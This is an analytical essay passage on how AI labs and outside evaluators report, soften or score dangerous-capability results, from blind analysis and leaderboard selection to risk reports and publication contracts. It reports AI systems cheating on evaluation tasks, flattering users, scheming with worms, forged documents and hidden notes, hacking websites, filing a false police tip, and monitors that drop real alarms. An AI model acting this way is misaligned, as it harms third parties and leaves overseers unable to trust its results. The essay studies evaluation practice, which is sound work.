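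People can also discard runs to keep an exciting result. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010) describes physicists in the 1960s who reported that the signal from a particle called the A2 was split into two peaks. They had thrown out whole runs in which the split didn't appear. The detector was so complicated that they could always find something wrong with a run if they looked. AI agent tests are complicated too, and a determined reviewer could probably find a defect in most of them.

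Oser also describes an imaginary student who searches for a new particle using ten cut-offs, and sets each one to whichever value in a narrow, reasonable range makes the signal strongest. In 1,000 simulated data sets that contained no particle, these small adjustments raised the chance of an apparently significant result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

### Blind analysis

Physicists' main remedy is blind analysis, which hides the answer from the people doing the analysis until they have finished making choices that could affect it. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, and he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees without telling him the exact figure. Without that figure he couldn't calculate the final answer, so he couldn't adjust his work to reach a particular result.

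A modern blind analysis goes roughly as follows.

1. The team chooses something to hide. KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, had a computer add a secret random number to its result and sometimes flip the sign. The physicists could see the disguised result move when they changed the analysis, but not whether it was moving towards the value they expected.
2. They complete the analysis on the disguised data. Oser advises them to list every check they would make if the answer turned out to be absurd, and to make all of those checks now.
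3. They write down which further checks they will make after seeing the answer, and what they will do if one of them fails.
4. A wider group decides when to reveal the answer. KTeV revealed its first result to its own members only a week before announcing it.
5. They publish the result. If they then find a mistake, they can correct it, but they report the original answer too and explain what they changed.

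A blind analysis lets people correct a result they know is wrong, as long as they show the correction. The last step matters because people sometimes think a blind analysis forces them to publish the wrong result.

Blinding has overturned at least one striking claim. In the early 1980s William Fairbank's group reported charges one third the size of an electron's on small metal spheres. Luis Alvarez suggested that the group add unknown random numbers to the data and analyse it again. When the group did this with new data, the effect disappeared.

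Critics say that blinding slows the work down and can hide a real discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who concentrated on removing background noise while looking for a rare particle decay. The decay turned out to be about a hundred times more common than the limit set by an earlier experiment, and the team could have seen it on the first day. A post to a physics mailing list, *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, objects that some errors appear only during the measurement, and that blinding makes it harder to study them or follow up surprises. It also argues that determined people can get around blinding, so honesty ultimately depends on character. These are fair points, but leaving part of the data open from the start removes much of the risk of missing something large. Blinding is also meant to guard against unconscious bias, which good character doesn't prevent.

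AI testers could copy some of this. They could debug a test on older models before running the new one, and fix the scoring rules in advance, much as medical researchers do when they preregister a trial. The people who decide whether a run is invalid could work without knowing which model produced it or how close its total score is to a threshold.

Full blinding would be harder. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time. Reviewers who look for cheating read transcripts this way, and a transcript usually shows whether the model succeeded. Blinding could also be dangerous if it delayed the discovery that a model needs tighter security. A lab could avoid this by letting its security staff see the raw scores immediately while the analysts stay blind.

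### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest AI example of testing many times and publishing once comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popularity. People put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on the site before a release, and that the public never saw most of the scores. They counted 27 variants from Meta in early 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

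A score is partly skill and partly luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average, even if the model variants being compared are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

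The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

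Arena is right about the noise, but a company benefits from that noise when it picks the best of many scores. The error range for each copy was roughly 21 points either way. If that is a 95% range, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

Arena's stronger argument is that voting continues after release, so a lucky score drifts back down. Safety evaluations usually have no such correction. A system card may report a test once, and the lab may never run it again on that model. The lab would also want to keep the most reassuring of several scores, which would make the model look safer than it is.

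The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the main issue, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently.

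Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they showed that companies could choose a lucky result, but not how much any company gained from it. The study doesn't cover safety evaluations, but it shows that large developers will test many versions of a model and make only one score public when the rules allow it.

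### How to score a run in which the model cheated

A team can also change a result without re-running the test by changing how it scores existing runs. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate rises from about 11 hours to 71 hours, or to more than 270 hours, depending on what counts as a success.

METR gives each model a set of about 230 tasks and usually lets it try each one about eight times. It then fits a curve for the probability that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours:

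*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A few cheating runs on long tasks can change *h* a lot because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. In eight attempts at a 16-hour task, it succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats twice. Drawing METR's curve through those two points gives three quite different answers, depending on how the cheating runs are treated.

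| How the two cheating runs count | Success on the 16-hour task | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 3 of 8 | 9.5 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 16 hours |
| As successes | 5 of 8 | 37 hours |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 71-hour estimate had a very wide error range. Counting the cheating runs as successes put the estimate far beyond the longest task in the set, which takes less than 30 hours.

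Whether the result looks anomalous also depends on the scoring rule. A result of 11 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour result would have been a startling jump.

Counting cheating as failure is defensible, because the model didn't do what the task was meant to measure, but it can underestimate a model that may also have been able to do the work honestly. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. Cheating can also depend on the wording of the instructions, as METR notes, so a stricter prompt might give a cleaner measurement, but it would also give a lab one more version of the test to choose from.

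Counting cheating as failure was already METR's standard method, so METR didn't pick the rule to suit this model. It also published the other two estimates.

METR had been similarly open about Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its estimate was about 12 hours using all the tasks, but only about 7 using those that weren't public. The gap could have meant the model had seen the public tasks in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on them. METR concluded that the difference probably came from a handful of tasks that suited the model, and it published both figures. It also tried several other reasonable ways of drawing the curve, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most of these alternatives lowered the estimates for recent models, so someone who found the headline figure alarming could have switched to one of them and justified the change as an improvement.

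Evaluators can apply even a fixed rule unevenly. Reviewing successful runs for cheating can only lower a model's measured time horizon, while reviewing failed runs for broken tasks can only raise it. An evaluator that checks for cheating much more thoroughly than for broken tasks will underestimate its models, even if it reviews each run carefully.

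## How results are delayed, softened or reinterpreted inside labs

METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see how much the result depended on one scoring rule. Labs rarely publish this much detail, so outsiders usually see only the final wording. The cases in this section became public because a company described its own mistake, an evaluator read a confidential document, or employees talked to reporters. Anonymous employees are the weakest of these sources, but they are sometimes the only one.

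### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The best-documented case of softening involves automated AI research. In an August 2026 risk report covering its models up to July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number matters because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and doesn't count speed-ups from more computing power or other inputs.

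METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by giving a figure of about two than by saying only that it was lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

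The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was probably true if the central estimate was below 2 and more likely to be too high than too low. But readers can't tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and a company at 1.97 needs to have its precautions ready now. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the wording very well, since "roughly two" would have given competitors hardly any more information.

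Anthropic warned readers that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to track further progress.

The company also had a practical reason to stay below the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the measures that Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached it. They include ambitious security research projects and a central log of all critical development work, which AI would search for human and AI insider threats. Anthropic also wanted its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. Mowshowitz judged that it was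 not close to finishing all of this. Nobody has shown that the unfinished work influenced the wording, so the connection is only inferred from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic did not keep that position for long. Cotra reports that in early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "twice as fast", which people have used for several different quantities.

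| Source | What it compares | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public report, August | Research with and without AI assistance | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | The same | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from the private report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| METR's assessment, October | Progress on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |
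| Informal staff polls, October | Staff members' speed at their own work, with and without the best internal model | About 12 |

METR's October figure doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about July, because it uses a different baseline and includes newer models. The figure is also very uncertain. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team settled on about 2, but that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark trend behind the estimate gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

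Even an exact measurement of the pace might not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's subjective estimate was that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8. That is below the threshold if only AI's contribution counts, but Anthropic has crossed it if the test is whether the pace has doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, takes the second view. When a threshold can be read either way and the estimate is close to it, the company that writes the report can choose the answer it prefers without saying anything false.

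Leaving out data can also soften a result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump in ability when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. That explanation no longer fits once the scores of unreleased models are added. By Mowshowitz's account, they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. An outsider who tracked only released models would therefore have seen a weaker trend than Anthropic's own staff did.

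The public version of the August report was also more reassuring about Anthropic's monitoring of its own models than the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that the two versions gave different impressions, but not that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since publishing the weaknesses of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a future model evade it.

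### A survey of 16 staff

In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how 16 staff members used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

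METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all said "no", that would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look more reassuring but makes little difference to the statistics. More importantly, Anthropic overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, the company was reporting such a speed-up.

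METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had presented weak evidence as if it were enough. METR also prepared a second review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

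METR was equally suspicious of the later staff polls. When Anthropic's employees said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, METR regarded this as very loose evidence, even though the number was alarming. Discounting surveys only when they are alarming, or only when they are reassuring, would bias an evaluator's conclusions.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described in detail how it overrode a warning about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

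Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague impression and released the model, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

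The numbers were less informative than they looked. People tend to like flattery, so an A/B test that measures how much users like a model will often score a flattering model as an improvement. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was training the model towards users' approval and then using approval as evidence that the training had worked. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked.

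OpenAI's admission of its own mistake is strong evidence, but the testers had reported an impression rather than a test result, and none had specifically flagged sycophancy. Testers probably also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI didn't publish how often that happens. The company promised to let such concerns block future releases even when the A/B tests look good. That promise will be hard to keep if the testers raise many false alarms.

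### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the case on October 9, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune and The Business Times covered the reaction, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

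The two months include the time it took Anthropic to notice, so they don't show that anyone withheld a known result. An earlier case suggests that failure to notice was a large part of the problem. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

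The lab's internal monitoring can also discard real alarms without any manager suppressing them. Automated monitors flag suspicious transcripts, a second stage filters out the likely false alarms, and staff then read about 50 transcripts a week. The second stage makes this work manageable by cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185. But Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also removed most of the real ones.

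A longer delay affected one of Anthropic's published risk ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The lack of alarms from those conversations could therefore be mistaken for a sign of safety. Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it rated the risk as very low in February 2026. In August it disclosed the gap itself and changed the February rating to "low". No one has published evidence that it knew earlier.

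### Shorter tests and slower papers

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, citing eight people who knew about the testing. Testers of GPT-4 had been given months. One of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, so a week-long test would probably have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

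Eight sources make it likely that testing time had shrunk, and Apollo's three days with Astra the following year fit that pattern. The sources didn't show that shorter tests had caused OpenAI to miss a specific danger. Automation could make up for some of the lost time, because a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. It helps less when testers don't yet know what they are looking for, as with the capabilities that surfaced late in GPT-4. A shorter schedule can also reduce the number of anomalous results without anyone hiding one, because testers run out of time to find them.

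The same month, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said the company was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One researcher alleged that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4, and had blocked another about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have seemed hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security flaws.

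If the allegation about Gemini is true, the company withheld a result because of what it showed. But the allegation comes from one anonymous researcher, and the paper isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to its findings, methods or timing. Concern for the company's image also doesn't fully explain the ChatGPT paper, since a company that wanted only to look good would have been glad to publish a rival's weaknesses.

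### Changing the rules near a threshold

A lab can leave a result unchanged but alter its consequences. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. After its August 2026 finding, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and within a month it had confirmed the rating and released the model.

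That could satisfy the wording of the 2025 rule, which asked OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards and let the company decide what was adequate. But many readers would have expected a "halt" to be longer and more complete. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much.

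That same August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company planned to revise its rules. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These are evidence-based written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. The incidents of that summer and autumn were a good reason for earlier reviews. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, which a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not prevent. A safety case may be better than a fixed threshold if it makes the company explain its reasoning. It may also be easier to satisfy, because the company both writes and judges the argument. The documents show that the rules changed soon after the rating, but not that OpenAI changed them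 to avoid the consequences.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised its own thresholds that year. The new threshold for biological weapons depends mainly on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other routes. The report also describes a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived. Anthropic most fears a feedback loop that produces the equivalent of 10³ to 10¹⁰ times more scale within a year. A doubling is tiny by comparison, and Anthropic may well be right to treat it as a warning sign. But this description also makes crossing the doubling threshold seem less serious, at a time when the company's own central estimate was just below it.

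Mowshowitz expects labs to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as over the threshold if it is obviously dangerous but technically below it. Mowshowitz thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made good decisions about what to release, but wants them to honour a threshold even when it seems not to fit the case. A company rushing to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply, and the rule was written in advance to prevent that.

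### Strong scores with no explanation

A lab can usually soften a result without changing a number or a rule, for example by publishing a high score and stating, without an argument, that the model is safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025, and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that the models were safe.

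OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests of its model o3. On one, o3 approached the maximum score, and on the other three it matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman argues that the scores seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly don't rule one out. OpenAI didn't explain how it had decided that o3 did not yet have this capability, or what result would have changed its mind.

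Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of weapons, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a less capable model could still be dangerous too. For one set of three hacking tests, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had passed two of them. DeepMind's hacking scores, however, were low enough to support its conclusion, although it didn't publish its thresholds.

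Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic interpreted one biology test differently for two models. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the test was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold, but didn't mention that it had stopped relying on the test. Both statements are public, so the evidence for the change is good. There may have been an innocent explanation, such as a different author who hadn't read the earlier document, but Anthropic didn't give one.

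Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often. Such a model would pass about 65% of the time under that rule (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts were independent, but only 10% of the time with a single attempt. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving models one attempt at tasks in AI research. DeepMind first did the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test in this area. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the higher figure, but anyone who read only the first report would have badly underestimated the model.

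Weak elicitation can also make models look less capable than they are. On part of a research benchmark, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests were too weak to show that its model was not dangerous, though that turned out to be true.

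Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common poor elicitation is. One commenter on the review argued, reasonably, that benchmark scores greatly exaggerate how useful a model is in practice, because real work needs long memory and continuous learning, so a model with a high score may pose little real danger. That may be true, but the labs should have made this kind of argument in their own reports.

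Labs have since improved. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its case on misalignment into eight claims and gave the evidence for each, so Mowshowitz could dispute some of them individually. Anthropic also named a score that would worry it about automated research. It thinks a model that scored about 85% on CoBench, a test of how well a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, could replace its research staff. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for an earlier version of Mythos. Because Anthropic named the score, readers can dispute the choice of 85% and know in advance what result the company would consider alarming.

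### Alarming results that labs published or acted on

Labs have also published results that made them look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's assessment of an early version of the model. Apollo advised against releasing that version, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. The model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. If the company had reported only on the finished model, few people would have known about the earlier findings.

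Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also revealed that Model 2 existed and said it had no plans to release the model. Keeping Model 2 internal is less clearly cautious than raising the risk estimate, because a company may withhold a model for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might fear helping its competitors.

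In the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that in one instance unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but concluded that the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal.

Anthropic also allowed harsh criticism of the report. It could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two weeks later, however, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of automated research.

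In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on trial and error, for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Stopping that work for eleven days is a large and measurable expense for a company with close competitors. However, both pauses followed incidents rather than scores on a planned evaluation. An incident that affects another company or crosses a network boundary is harder to dismiss as a bug in the test, and outsiders may learn of it anyway. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats a worrying score that only its own staff have seen.

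### Has any lab hidden a dangerous result completely?

No lab has been publicly proven to have wholly concealed the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The allegation about the Gemini paper comes closest, but it is anonymous and concerns a comparison between models, not a finding that one had crossed a dangerous threshold. In the documented cases, outsiders eventually got at least a vague or late version of the result.

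The lack of a proven case of concealment is only weak evidence that none has occurred. If, purely for illustration, one concealed result in four eventually became public, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that three real cases all stayed hidden. The chance of exposure is probably lowest for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer can discover the unreported ability. Mowshowitz viewed Anthropic's August report favourably on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

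Softening is much better documented, partly because there are two versions to compare. METR could show how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2 only because it had read the private report, and its agreement with Anthropic limited what it could tell the public.

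## Who controls what third-party evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, and the lab usually sets conditions on what they may publish. Labs have loosened those conditions a lot since 2023. Under the newest agreements that evaluators have described, a lab can't block a whole report, but it can still remove much of the evidence behind the conclusions. These terms are better documented than most of the pressures on evaluators, because OpenAI has published parts of its contracts and METR describes its agreements in its reports.

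### Early tests and OpenAI's contracts

METR did its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the release. The team, which then belonged to the Alignment Research Center, couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never tested the version that OpenAI released. METR later asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

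OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its own system card. If the company had left out something alarming, METR would have had no right to correct the record. Nothing suggests this happened, but outsiders would have had no way to find out.

By late 2025, OpenAI's contracts let evaluators publish non-commercial research if it revealed no confidential information and OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The company printed excerpts from these contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts don't list any grounds on which OpenAI must approve a text, and they set no deadline for a reply.

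OpenAI's terms define confidential information very broadly, to include every version and snapshot of a model that the public can't yet use, everything those models produce, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. Whether a version counts as public depends on its status on the date the evaluator wants to publish. Results on a finished model become easier to publish once it is on sale, but a snapshot that OpenAI retrains or abandons never becomes public. Some of the most alarming results come from such snapshots. For example, Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version, and the public knows about it because Anthropic published it. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo would have needed written permission to publish a similar finding itself.

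One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a warning about a particular model is mostly of historical interest. Another makes the contract's terms confidential too, so an evaluator that signed it couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their wording varies, so some evaluators may not have accepted all of these terms.

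OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It also argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share more with evaluators. Evaluators of GPT-5 got early snapshots and versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review, and METR has said the review didn't change the conclusions of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. These examples show that OpenAI has approved substantial reports, but not how many it refused or how many evaluators never submitted a finding because they expected a refusal.

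Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a lab may want to hide and why. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have a product that cost tens of millions of dollars to make. Details of safeguards help people get around them, and details of a model's design help competitors. A design leak could be expensive, because better designs are estimated to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The paper also lists less respectable motives. Secrecy about training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and vagueness about versions lets it submit one model for testing and sell another.

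Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when an evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep from it. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep secret. Evaluators often keep their test questions secret because a lab that sees the questions could train on them, even by accident.

Technical fixes can reduce the overlap between what evaluators need to know and what labs need to keep secret. For example, a lab could give each version of a model an arbitrary ID number, so that an evaluator can confirm which version it tested without learning how it was built. But a lab can safely show an evaluator many things that it can't safely make public, so evaluators with good access will always know more than they can publish.

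METR also restricts what its own staff know, sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the AI lab from leaks but leaves few people at METR able to challenge a colleague's interpretation of the most sensitive results.

### Leaving without public notice

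In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which they had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to correct facts or add information.

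However, a company could leave the project before it approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. So readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named started and then dropped out.

When a company leaves an evaluation project without public notice, outsiders learn very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 companies join, that 40% of joiners and non-joiners alike have a serious problem, and that companies leave if the evaluator finds one. Then 700 companies never joined and 120 joined and left, so only 15% of the absent companies are hiding a finding. An outsider who sees that a company is absent should raise their estimate that it has a serious problem from 40% to 49%. If departures were public, the outsider would know that all 120 companies that left had one.

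The option to leave also gives a company influence over the evaluator even if it stays. There are only a few leading labs, so an evaluator that loses one loses a large share of its work, which gives it a reason to write gently while the project is under way. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions such as how hard to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

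Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but it introduces bias if the evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Testers who recheck only alarming scores create a similar bias, because errors in the reassuring scores go uncorrected. METR marked redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not mark the places where companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards. Its candour is a good sign, but readers still can't tell how much its relationships with the companies changed the text.

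### Anthropic gives up its veto

Anthropic's agreements with METR became more open over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR could therefore compare the public version with the internal one, but it still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

METR also preserved its criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by publishing its original review alongside the one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections (METR, 2026). It recommended that readers use the original and explained the differences in an appendix to each. A lab deserves some credit for correcting its argument after a negative review, but readers should still be able to see the argument it first considered adequate.

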